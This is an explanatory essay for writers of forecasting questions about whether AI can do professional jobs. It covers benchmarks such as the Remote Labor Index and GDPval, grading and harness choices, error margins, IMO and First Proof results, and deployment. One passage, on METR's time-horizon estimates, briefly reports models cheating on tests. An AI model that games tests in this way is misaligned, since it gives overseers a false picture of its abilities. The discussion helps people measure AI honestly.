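AI can do 60% of the tasks by simple count, 52% when weighted by importance and 80% when weighted by hours. A question with a 75% threshold resolves YES on the last measure and NO on the other two. O*NET records how often people do a task but not how long it takes, so a writer who wants to weight by hours needs another source. The question should also name the O*NET release, since O*NET revises its lists.

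The study behind MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) tested AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks drawn from O*NET categories, with over 17,000 evaluations by people who work in the jobs concerned. It estimated that on tasks that take a person three or four hours, AI's success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. That doesn't mean AI could do 65% of anyone's job, because the study left out work that isn't text-based. Its projection of 80–95% success by 2029 is for work of minimally sufficient quality, which may be well below what a good professional delivers.

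The same announcement by MIT FutureTech mentions findings that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The two studies cover different work, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but part of the gap may come from dividing a job into separate tasks. A freelancer has to turn a client's vague request into something the client will accept, whereas someone who tests a single task has usually written a clear request and gathered the files beforehand.

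Task lists also represent responsibility poorly. "Prepare financial statements" describes the document but not the person who has to answer for it if the tax office questions it two years later. O*NET collects ratings of responsibility, contact with others and the consequences of errors, but criteria that copy only the task statements will omit them. Client contact is easier to include than responsibility. For example, the criteria could require the system to work with real clients who reply late and contradict themselves.

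Noticing what needs doing is the hardest ability to list, because naming a task tells the AI that it needs doing. If a test includes the instruction "obtain the missing invoices", the AI already knows that invoices are missing. Whitlock knew because the builder's costs looked too low for the number of houses he had finished. Patel's standard in Taylor's collection handles this fairly well by requiring the AI to do his company's taxes from start to finish, including finding the missing pieces and emailing people for invoices. A test for accountants could go further by providing the client's mailbox and last year's accounts, with a third of the invoices removed, and asking only for this year's accounts.

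## Can a benchmark score stand in for doing the job?

A test like that for Whitlock's job would cost money to build, and somebody would have to grade the accounts. Most question writers prefer a test that someone else already runs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring method, used to compare AI models. If a question resolves YES when a model reaches 80% on a named leaderboard, the resolver only has to look up a number.

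AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey of 421 people in which five of the eight main questions asked respondents to forecast the best score on a benchmark. The organisers could compare these forecasts with real scores within months, which they couldn't have done with a forecast like "AI will replace engineers".

Sources change, though. The same survey asked whether OpenAI would report that its models had reached certain risk levels in four categories. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework that defined those levels, and two of the four questions became unresolvable. The survey also gave 35% as the best existing score on a cybersecurity benchmark, although a US government institute had already measured 45%.

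The bigger drawback of using a benchmark is that it can include only tasks its builders can package and grade. Two benchmarks built from professional work show how much this leaves out.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects. Most came from freelancers on the job platform Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

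Mazeika and colleagues started from Upwork's 64 categories of work and kept 23. They dropped physical work, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a site's search ranking), and work that graders can't easily inspect in a web viewer (such as back-end programming). They also dropped anything that requires talking to the client or working in a team, which would exclude Whitlock's phone call to the builder. They accept that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out.

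Three graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. They decide by majority whether the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

An AI's work can meet one half of this test and fail the other. For example, its logo might be slightly worse than the freelancer's but good enough to use. The grading scale has no obvious place for that logo, yet many clients would take it for $50 instead of paying $200 for the freelancer's. Whitlock's employer made a similar trade. Clients could therefore be switching to AI for cheap work even if the automation rate is low.

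Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement this high is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two graders who each approved 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex, and by then the resolution of a question with a 50% threshold may depend on borderline projects.

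When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the best system passed 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, two Anthropic models led the leaderboard, Fable 5 with 15.8% and Opus 4.8 with 8.3%.

The test had changed too. At launch, an agent could spend up to $30 on a project, and the first evaluations had a one-hour limit. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, better software and a second agent to criticise their drafts. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The extra resources probably don't explain most of the rise, since Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements. But anyone forecasting the 2026 score in 2025 also had to predict how much the testers would let agents spend.

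### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mostly digital occupations that pay the most in total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert seven hours. The headline scores come from a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation.

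Experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human's without being told which was which, and each comparison took over an hour. The blinding wasn't perfect, partly because one model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

When GDPval launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 83.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro*. OpenAI has since built an internal follow-up, "GDPval v2", and in November 2026 it announced a gain of 6.2 points on it, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. A forecast question that names only "GDPval" could therefore refer to either version.

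The 83% score counts ties as successes. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 won 50% of its comparisons and tied another 21%. If two equally good experts tied 21% of the time, each would win or tie 60.5% of comparisons, so parity on this measure is nearer 60% than 50%. Question writers who set a 60% threshold therefore have to state whether ties count.

In spring 2026, the best models were matching professionals on most GDPval tasks but on only about one in 24 RLI projects. RLI projects take longer and mostly call for images, video or 3D models, which AI handles less well than text. By choosing the benchmark, someone could have supported either the claim that AI could do remote work or the claim that it couldn't.

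### Epoch AI's objection

In February 2026, Epoch AI argued that scores like these don't show when AI will be able to take over a job. GPT-5.2 had matched experts on GDPval, yet AI's effects on the economy were still small, so GDPval was failing as an early sign of automation. Epoch attributed this to benchmarks needing clean tasks with a definite end. It added that when AI takes over one task, the worker moves to another that AI can't yet do. If AI writes better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, for example, the hard part becomes asking good follow-ups during the recording. People who reduce a job to one task will therefore tend to forecast its automation too early.

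The economic evidence is the weakest part of this argument because GPT-5.2 was about two months old when Epoch published. Patwardhan and colleagues had already pointed out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread, which makes economic data a late indicator of what a technology can do. Two months after a model reached parity, the economy would look much the same whether or not the model could do the jobs. This reply defends GDPval as a measure of ability, but it doesn't support using the score as a sign that employers have switched to AI.

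The complaint that benchmark tasks are too clean is harder to answer. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's prompts supply the full context, and the models did worse when the researchers removed some of it. Epoch partly attributes the problem to the need for automatic grading, but hiring expert graders evidently doesn't fix it, because people grade both GDPval and the RLI and the tasks still include everything the AI needs.

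A newer test gives some idea of how much context matters. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. In one assignment, a model works on a mock private equity deal and has to find the facts in about 2,000 files. The best model scored 12% across all fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In March, GPT-5.4 had scored 87.3% on a set of modelling tasks for investment bankers. The GDPx assignments are probably harder in other ways too, so missing context may explain only part of the gap.

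Mazeika and colleagues answer the point about workers moving to other tasks. Calculators replaced human calculators but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. An AI that could do all current remote work, without having specialised in the test, would probably have skills general enough to learn the new jobs too. This is plausible for a system that scores close to 100%, but we can infer little from it about one that scores 50%, and most questions set their thresholds well below 100%.

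Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, also written for Epoch, take a more moderate position. They expect scores on the RLI, GDPval and a third benchmark to rise as AI becomes more useful. In their view, AI that earned near-perfect scores would change professional work much as coding agents have changed programming, with people doing less of the work themselves and more delegating and checking, but the scores would not show that AI could replace the whole worker.

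That seems right, so question writers can reasonably use a benchmark score to settle whether AI matches a worker on single tasks. For a claim about the whole job, they can combine the score with other conditions, such as the ability to notice that a third of the invoices are missing.

### One model, several scores

Even a question about single tasks needs more than a benchmark's name and a percentage, because the same model can get very different scores on the same test.

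METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR (2026) warned that the measurement depended heavily on such choices. A question that resolves YES when a model reaches 40 hours, roughly a working week, would resolve NO on the first figure and YES on the other two. The criteria should therefore state how to count attempts that break the test's rules. The simplest choice is to count them as failures, since an accountant who copied last year's figures wouldn't get credit for finishing quickly.

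The harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, can matter just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out how unfamiliar, game-like environments operate. A footnote explains that OpenAI's harness changed two settings to match real use better. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026): 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing context, and 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models. For a question about replacing workers, the higher figure may be more relevant, because an employer would use the best harness available. Either choice is defensible if the question names the harness before anyone knows the scores.

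A benchmark's tests may be faulty. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved everything correctly might score only 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Under a 90% threshold, a model that remembered the expected answers could pass where an excellent engineer would fail. OpenAI also found many faulty items in its audit of SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Before setting a threshold, a question writer should find out what a perfect worker would score. The writer should also specify in the criteria what happens if the publisher corrects or withdraws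 the test.

Resolution criteria also need to say how many attempts the AI gets at each problem. AI Digest didn't count OpenAI o3's 71.7% score on SWE-bench Verified because it came from the best of five attempts at each problem. Engineers at work don't usually have hidden tests they could use to find out which of five attempts was correct.

Sometimes a score covers only part of the test. The Decoder first reported Fable 5's RLI score as 16.1%, based on 218 of the 240 projects. If the model had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. A question with a 15% threshold could have resolved too early on the partial result. IBTimes UK describes a comparison on another benchmark in which OpenAI's score covered 122 tasks and Anthropic's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. Counting missing tasks as failures until someone grades them avoids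 both problems.

The criteria should also specify who grades. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI and calibrated it on older models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human graders gave them 6.25% and 8.33%. One of GPT-5.5's projects included an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator instead of the 3D model the client had asked for. To catch this, a grader has to open the 3D file, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it may be good enough for a question about which model is best, but not for one about whether a model's score passes a threshold.

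Two Manifold markets on the RLI handle these choices differently. *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* resolves according to the official leaderboard. In March 2026, its seven traders gave 2027 a 65% chance. The market is easy to resolve, but testers could help produce a YES by tripling the budget, and the criteria don't cover new versions of the benchmark.

Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, which copies a question from AI Digest's 2026 survey, has rules for new versions, contaminated training data and models evaluated after the deadline. The forecaster Eli Lifland is the final judge. The question also requires the AI to cost no more than humans would. To calculate the limit, the resolver counts the projects the AI solved, takes the same number of the cheapest projects on the list and adds up what humans charged for them. The resolver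 then adds the price of the most expensive one for each project the AI failed.

This could exclude the official top score. Fable 5 passed about 38 projects. If the 38th cheapest project cost $50, which is only a guess, the limit for all 240 projects would be at most $12,000. Fable 5's budget allowed it to spend up to $36,000, though it may have spent much less. A trader who watches only the leaderboard could lose money on this clause because the leaderboard doesn't track these costs.

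### The margin of error

Suppose a question resolves YES if an AI can do at least half of a certain kind of accounting task, and a tester gives it 200 of them. The AI succeeds on 100, so the measured rate is 50%. If the 200 tasks are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 7 points, so the true success rate on such tasks could easily be anywhere from 43% to 57%.

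The writer has to say whether the estimate must reach 50% or whether the lower end of the margin must. Under the first rule, the AI needs 100 successes. Under the second, it needs 114. The choice has a large effect on which systems pass:

| True success rate | Chance of passing if the estimate must reach 50% | Chance of passing if the lower bound must reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 9% | under 0.1% |
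| 50% | 53% | 3% |
| 55% | 93% | 31% |
| 60% | nearly 100% | 83% |

The first rule produces more false YES resolutions and the second more false NOs. A system with a true rate of 55% should pass, but under the second rule it usually fails. The estimate is a reasonable choice if testers will measure only one system. Questions about AI more often depend on the best score by any model, though, which favours lucky models. If ten models each have a true rate of 45% and their luck is independent, the chance that at least one scores 50% or more is about 60%. Models tend to fail on the same tasks, so the effect would be smaller in practice, but it's still a good reason to require the lower bound or a second test on new tasks.

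Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for the RLI, but the same formula gives Fable 5's 15.8% a margin of error of 4 to 5 points. GDPval has only five public tasks per occupation, so a score for any one occupation could be off by about 40 points. These margins don't account for what a benchmark leaves out, however many tasks it has.

### From the benchmark to the job

Question writers can have forecasters estimate the time between an AI reaching a benchmark score and doing the job, instead of assuming that the score stands in for the job. The "Benchmark Gap" series of Manifold markets does this.

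Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #5* is a market on whether people will be using AI models as entry-level data analysts, data scientists or statisticians less than two years after a single model solves at least 95% of the problems in three sets, mostly in mathematics. In December 2025, eight traders put the chance at 67%.

A former data analyst objected in the comments that mathematics had been a small part of the job. Most of the work was turning vague problems into mathematical ones, making charts and explaining results to people who don't do mathematics. Another trader asked whether a start-up selling an AI analyst that didn't work very well would count. The creator promised to try the product and judge it, but to resolve YES if that proved impossible and no other information was available. That default could easily produce a false YES, since companies often advertise AI workers before the products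 work well. The creator also clarified that the AI has to fill the role of a full entry-level worker, which excludes tools that analysts use, though no human has to lose a job.

Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #9* asks how many years will pass between a model beating the hardest current software engineering benchmarks and the end of hiring for "software engineer", as people understood the job in 2025. The question can resolve even if some engineers stay employed but only manage AI, or if a few small companies refuse to change. If the job disappears before a model beats the benchmarks, the answer is zero.

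In February 2026, the expected gap was 8.1 years, with a 45% chance of more than ten. Only five people had traded, and they gave almost the same probability to every year from the second to the tenth, so the figure is hardly a considered forecast. Still, it differs sharply from the assumption that a model that beats the benchmarks can replace the engineer. Traders in other markets in the series were more optimistic. In one, they put a 73% chance on industry having entry-level AI programmers within two years of a model becoming superhuman at competitive programming.

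All of these markets were still open in February 2026, so they hadn't yet produced a measured gap. When they do, the start date may be as hard to agree on as the end date. A developer may never test a new model on an old set of problems, or a model may appear to solve the problems before an audit finds that they were faulty. The creator of #9 allows minor variations of a benchmark, which helps if its publisher replaces a few bad items. A firmer rule would set the start date as the day a named leaderboard first shows the required score, and keep that date even if someone later finds fault with the test.

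## What published evidence should the criteria demand?

Most claims about professional work have no leaderboard where everyone can see the same score on the same day, so the resolver depends on whatever somebody publishes, which may be a press release, a paper or a trial. The question writer has to decide beforehand which of these will count and how many are required.

### One favourable study

The 2019 post *How to write good AI forecasting questions + Question Database* describes a question that resolves YES if an article in a reputable journal finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. According to the post, these criteria don't cover the case where an article finds the software better for HR meetings but worse for most other recordings.

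Even if every article gave a clean result, the question would have a bigger problem, because a single favourable article resolves it YES however many unfavourable ones appear. Suppose the software and human transcribers are equally accurate, and 20 research teams compare them before the deadline. With a standard significance test, each team has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding the software better. The chance that at least one team does so is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the article doesn't need a statistically significant difference, each team has about an even chance of measuring fewer errors for the software, and with only five teams the chance of a YES is about 97%.

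If the studies are independent, requiring two significant results lowers the 40% to about 9%, and requiring three lowers it to about 1%. But three papers that use the same recordings, or that the same company paid for, may all be wrong for the same reason.

The question also doesn't define the human baseline. "People" could mean professional transcribers who can replay the recording, or volunteers who hear it once. A study of Whitlock's job could compare AI with accounting students and still report that AI beats "accountants".

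A repaired version for her job might read:

> This question resolves YES if at least three studies find that the same AI system, or newer versions of it, makes fewer material errors than accountants with five to ten years' experience when preparing year-end accounts for UK companies with under fifty employees. The difference must be statistically significant in each study. The studies must not share data or authors, and their research teams must have no financial tie to the developer. At least two thirds of all studies that make this comparison for that system and meet these independence requirements must favour the system.

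The last sentence counts contrary results only if they come from studies of the same system or its successors. AI changes quickly, so a 2027 study in which an old model lost to accountants is poor evidence about a 2029 model.

### The test that nobody runs

These conditions make a false YES much less likely, but they require three separate teams to do a lot of work. Suppose each study needs 200 sets of accounts. For each set, an accountant spends eight hours and two graders spend two hours each, all at £40 an hour. Each study would then cost 200 × 12 × £40, or £96,000, excluding the AI. A developer might fund this, but it would fail the independence condition because it has a stake in the result, and nobody else may want to fund it.

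If a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that a capable system will exist, and only a 30% chance that, if it exists, anyone will run the studies in time, she should forecast 21%. Her readers will probably take the 21% as doubt about AI. The 2019 post's example is a superhuman player of the video game *Angry Birds*. A yearly contest existed, but it attracted little interest and the scores had been getting worse, so the forecast depended mostly on whether anyone with money and skill would enter.

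One of the post's own questions, about a high-school mathematics exam, avoids this problem. It can resolve YES on a credible report that an AI scored at least 70% on a named set of problems. It can also do so if a council of experts is 95% confident either that a competent lab could build such a system if it tried, or that a result on another test is equally impressive. These alternatives replace a measurement with an opinion, but they keep the question from depending on one exam. For an occupation, allowing another test is probably the more useful alternative, because experts can compare two sets of accounts more easily than they can judge a system that nobody has built.

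A simpler option is to annul the question if nobody runs the test. Forecasters then estimate the chance that AI passes, given that someone tries. That estimate tends to be higher than the chance that AI is capable, because companies prefer to run tests they expect to pass. If the question matters enough, the writer should find somebody to pay for the test before publishing the question.

### What each kind of evidence proves

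The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company announcement | The developer claims the result | Almost everything about how the system got it | None |
| Technical report | The settings and scores the developer chose to publish | Failed runs and human help that the developer left out | Days or weeks |
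| Preprint | A method that outsiders can criticise | Whether any competent outsider has read it | Weeks or months |
| Peer-reviewed paper | A few specialists found no fatal fault | Whether the system would do it again | Six months to two years |
| Independent replication | The result doesn't depend on the developer | Whether the test resembles the job | Days to months, if outsiders can use the system |
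| Preregistered trial against professionals | The system beat a specified kind of worker on a measure chosen in advance | Whether the result holds for other employers and tasks | A year or more |

In a preregistered trial, the researchers publish their tasks, sample size and analysis before they collect any data, so they can't pick the measure on which AI did best after seeing the results. Such a trial is the strongest evidence in the table for a claim about an occupation, and the least likely to exist by the deadline.

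Peer review catches missing comparisons, bad statistics and conclusions that go further than the data, and an anonymous specialist has little reason to flatter an AI company. But referees seldom rerun the system, and they can't if the developer hasn't released it. Review is also slow. The best score on GDPval rose by about 35 points in under six months, so after a year in review, a paper may describe a model that few people still use. The developer may even have retired it, in which case readers can't test it either.

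Replication can be much quicker than journal publication. If a model is public and the test is cheap, an outside group can repeat the result within days. It makes more sense to require an independent replication, and to accept peer review as one way to show that the method was sound, than to require only a journal article.

### Gold medals, with and without official marks

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students solve six hard problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. On 19 July 2025 an OpenAI researcher announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level under the same time limits, without tools or internet access (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced a gold-medal score for Google DeepMind. IMO graders had marked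 DeepMind's solutions, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35 points out of 42. The IMO had not confirmed OpenAI's result, although OpenAI published its proofs for anyone to check.

Official marks show that the proofs are correct, but not how the companies produced them. Dolinar said the IMO could not validate their methods, including how much computing they used and whether humans were involved, or confirm whether the results could be reproduced, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*.

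Even marks from the contest's own graders need care. One grader wrote in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops, asking graders to mark AI solutions on the spot. In the official process, graders use a confidential marking scheme and consult each other to keep their marks consistent. The grader also noted that students' marks are published even when they score zero on a problem. A company that did badly could withhold its results.

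Whether AI met the gold threshold depended on luck. OpenAI's and DeepMind's models solved the same five problems, which was just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes those five as no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth as much harder than anything it had solved. With one more hard problem on the exam, the same models might have missed gold, and the forecast question would have resolved differently.

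A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each claimed a perfect score. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading and had allowed no human intervention. An American investor tested four other models on the problems and announced on LinkedIn that each had scored 42 out of 42. His test was independent of the developers, but readers had no evidence for the marks beyond his own claim.

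Markets on these results resolved in opposite ways because their criteria required different evidence. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* required only that an AI "win Gold" in 2025, and its creator resolved the mathematics entry YES.

A Polymarket question with more than $1 million in trades also asked whether any AI would get a gold medal in 2025, but it had the opposite result. The last trades shown in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* put No at 99.9 cents. The question named two prize competitions as its sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO prize. The Grand Challenge called for an open-source system that writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Thaman (2025) pointed out in *gdm claims gold medal*, on the challenge's discussion channel, that DeepMind's model was not open and did not use Lean. Another participant called the challenge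 "sort of dead", and a third said that nobody had ever officially established formal rules for it, so traders were betting on an announcement that the competition had no clear plans to make.

Polymarket used the same wording again for 2026. In mid-June, before the contest, Yes traded at 82 cents, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. By 23 August, after AI had scored full marks, Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* showed a chance of between 15% and 22%. The price probably fell because traders had by then read the detailed rules, but only about $10,000 had changed hands, so a few traders could have moved it.

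Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already objected to the open-source condition because it could make a prediction fail even if the ability existed. In 2022 he put the probability that AI would win gold by 2025 above 16%, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano put it below 8%. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* dropped the open-source condition and resolves YES if either man acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. This avoids a false NO on a technicality, but traders have to guess what would convince either man. Christiano later clarified on Manifold that he would count only a system built before the 2025 contest.

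A fourth market, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), covered publicly available models. It resolved NO on 29 July because MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had tested these models and none came close to gold. A trader objected that a new preprint reported success with an existing model. The creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints. For instance, they had told it to try induction on one problem, a hint that is much easier to give once you have seen the solution.

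The objector also thought nine days after the contest was too soon to settle the question, and he had a point. Huang and Yang claim success with three models, at least one of which was available before the contest, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, which appears to be a later version of the same preprint. The creator had offered a good test of such claims. He would pay every YES trader twice what they would have won if the same prompts took the same models to gold or near it on the 2026 problems. Nobody can tune a prompt to problems that don't exist yet, so a rerun on next year's exam is a fairer replication than a second attempt at this year's.

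### Manuscripts, an enzyme and two rejected results

Unlike contest problems, new research has no agreed solutions to check against. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, before journals had reviewed them. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). A computer has checked every step of a Lean proof, which most human referees don't do, but a specialist still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. A resolver could therefore count the Lean results after that fairly short check, but should wait for referees on the rest.

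Neither check gives a success rate. Solving 722 problems out of 1,000 is very different from solving 722 out of 100,000, so the criteria should require the developer to publish how many problems the model attempted. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids this problem by testing models on a random sample of conjectures from recent papers, including those the models fail to solve. A random sample better suits a question about substitution, because an employer can't send an accountant only the clients whose accounts the accountant will get right.

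A question about AI doing a researcher's job should require a full record of what people gave the system, including files, prompts and corrections. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026). Referees could confirm every fact about the enzyme without learning how much the model had found out for itself.

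Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided part of this problem by using research questions from unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

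The original authors were well placed to see where the agents went wrong, although people who have spent months on their own answer may be hard to please. Two papers are also too few to estimate a success rate reliably. If authors would accept half of all such attempts, they would still have a 25% chance of rejecting both. A larger study could mix the agents' papers with human attempts and hide which were which.

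### First Proof

In mathematics, the most careful attempt to address these difficulties is First Proof, a test that a team of mathematicians started in February 2026. Its first ten problems were lemmas (smaller results used to prove a bigger one) from the team's own unpublished papers. The team posted them and gave everyone a week to prove them.

Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that OpenAI's model appeared to solve five problems and Google DeepMind's six, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Together they solved as many as eight, at least partially. The best public models had solved only two in the team's own tests, and outsiders added one more after a week of work. The companies may have had better models, better harnesses or help from mathematicians. Google said no human had intervened, but nobody outside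 the company could check that.

For the second round, the First Proof team ran the models itself. A company with an unreleased model had to package it so that the team could prompt it directly. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) covers ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses that academic groups had built around public models. Harvard FAS reports that neither the people who ran the tests nor the referees knew which system was which. Two or three referees read each answer and gave it one of four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof in the top two grades, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics.

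Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that only OpenAI and the three academic groups agreed to these rules, so Google's system, which had done best in February, wasn't tested. If a question asks what the best AI can do, a low score doesn't justify a NO when that AI's developer won't submit it for testing. The writer could limit the question to systems that outsiders can run. That limit is reasonable for a claim about substitution, because an employer can't use a system that the developer keeps to itself.

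A third round followed on 14 October 2026, with five systems and ten new problems. ProofCouncil passed nine, GPT-6 Astra passed seven, and the others passed four, three and none. *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining these results with the second round's, because the problems and the scoring had changed. The survey also discloses that nine of its authors had developed or led one of the systems in the second round, so a resolver who wants three independent reports should not count the survey as one of them.

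*First Proof* (2026) comes close to what a question about professionals needs. It used unseen work from real projects, outsiders controlled the system, and experts graded the results blind. But it covers only part of the job, which it describes as the last and best-specified stage of research, after someone has already chosen the question and the framework. An accounting test would have a similar gap if it gave an AI all of the builder's invoices and asked for his accounts.

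### Time for the evidence to appear

Good evidence is usually published after the event it describes. Suppose there is a 20% chance in each of three years that a system first passes the required test, and publication takes a year. A question that closes at the end of the third year and requires a published result has a 40% chance of resolving YES, although the chance that a system passes by then is 60%. A grace period avoids this problem by setting one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence.

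Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* gave companies one month after the 2025 contest to finish and publish their results. The creator wanted to allow enough time for this, but not enough for the solutions to enter a model's training data. Traders noticed that a company could spend the month trying different versions of its system and report the one that worked. The creator accepted this risk because he couldn't think of a check that would prevent it without also excluding DeepMind's announcements.

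A month is enough for an exam that everyone sits on the same dates, but too short for journal publication, or even for graders to work through 200 sets of accounts. Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*, by contrast, has no fixed limit. If anyone doubts a claim, the creator will discuss it and delay the resolution "as needed". That protects against a rushed answer but could leave traders waiting for years.

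For a test of accountants' work, a writer could use something like this:

> The system must complete the test by 31 December 2029. Reports count if they appear by 31 December 2030 and state the date of the test and the version of the system. Once enough reports have appeared for a YES, the resolver waits 60 days for contrary reports or corrections and then decides. The resolver does not declare a NO before 1 January 2031. Reports that appear after 31 December 2030 do not change the answer, except for corrections within the 60 days.

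The 60 days would have given people time to examine the disputed preprint in 2025. A writer who insists on peer review should probably allow two years for reports, or count a preprint posted by the deadline if a journal later accepts it. Forecasting should close on the first date, 31 December 2029. Otherwise people can earn points during the following year by forecasting after they have read the results.

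## Must the system be in use, and must jobs disappear?

An AI could prepare 200 test sets of accounts better than any accountant before any firm had paid for it. Question writers who want more than a test result can add a deployment condition, which requires proof that the system does the work for real clients or employers. Some also require human jobs to disappear. A system can meet the deployment condition without anyone losing a job, and jobs can also disappear for reasons unrelated to AI.

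### What real use adds, and what it mixes in

Real clients bring the parts of a job that are hardest to put in a test. The builder leaves a third of his invoices in a van, and nobody tidies his records before they reach the system. If the firm gives the system every job that comes in, the cases are also unselected, whereas a tester tends to choose cases with complete files and a known answer. Errors also have consequences. If Dana Whitlock's firm files the wrong accounts, the client may have to pay a penalty, and the firm may have to compensate him. So a partner who still pays for the system after a year of real work has judged it with her own money at risk.

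But firms also turn down AI for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Whitlock's partners were ready to switch, but their insurance policy prevented it. In other professions, the law reserves the work for licensed humans, or the developer refuses to accept liability for mistakes. Price can work for or against adoption, since a good system may cost more than the worker and a developer may sell a poor one at a loss to win customers. Out of habit, a partner who has worked with Whitlock for eleven years may not look at alternatives until Whitlock leaves.

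A forecast that a system will be in use depends on capability, legal and insurance permission, and adoption, so two people can publish the same figure while disagreeing by a factor of two about the technology. One gives a capable system a 70% chance, permission 80%, and adoption in time 50%, which comes to 28%. The other gives a capable system only 35%, but expects no legal or insurance obstacle and puts adoption in time at 80%, which also comes to 28%.

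### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists still have jobs, and a *New York Times* article, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, reported that AI was making them more efficient without putting any of them out of work. The article presented the failed prediction as a warning about current forecasts for other cognitive work.

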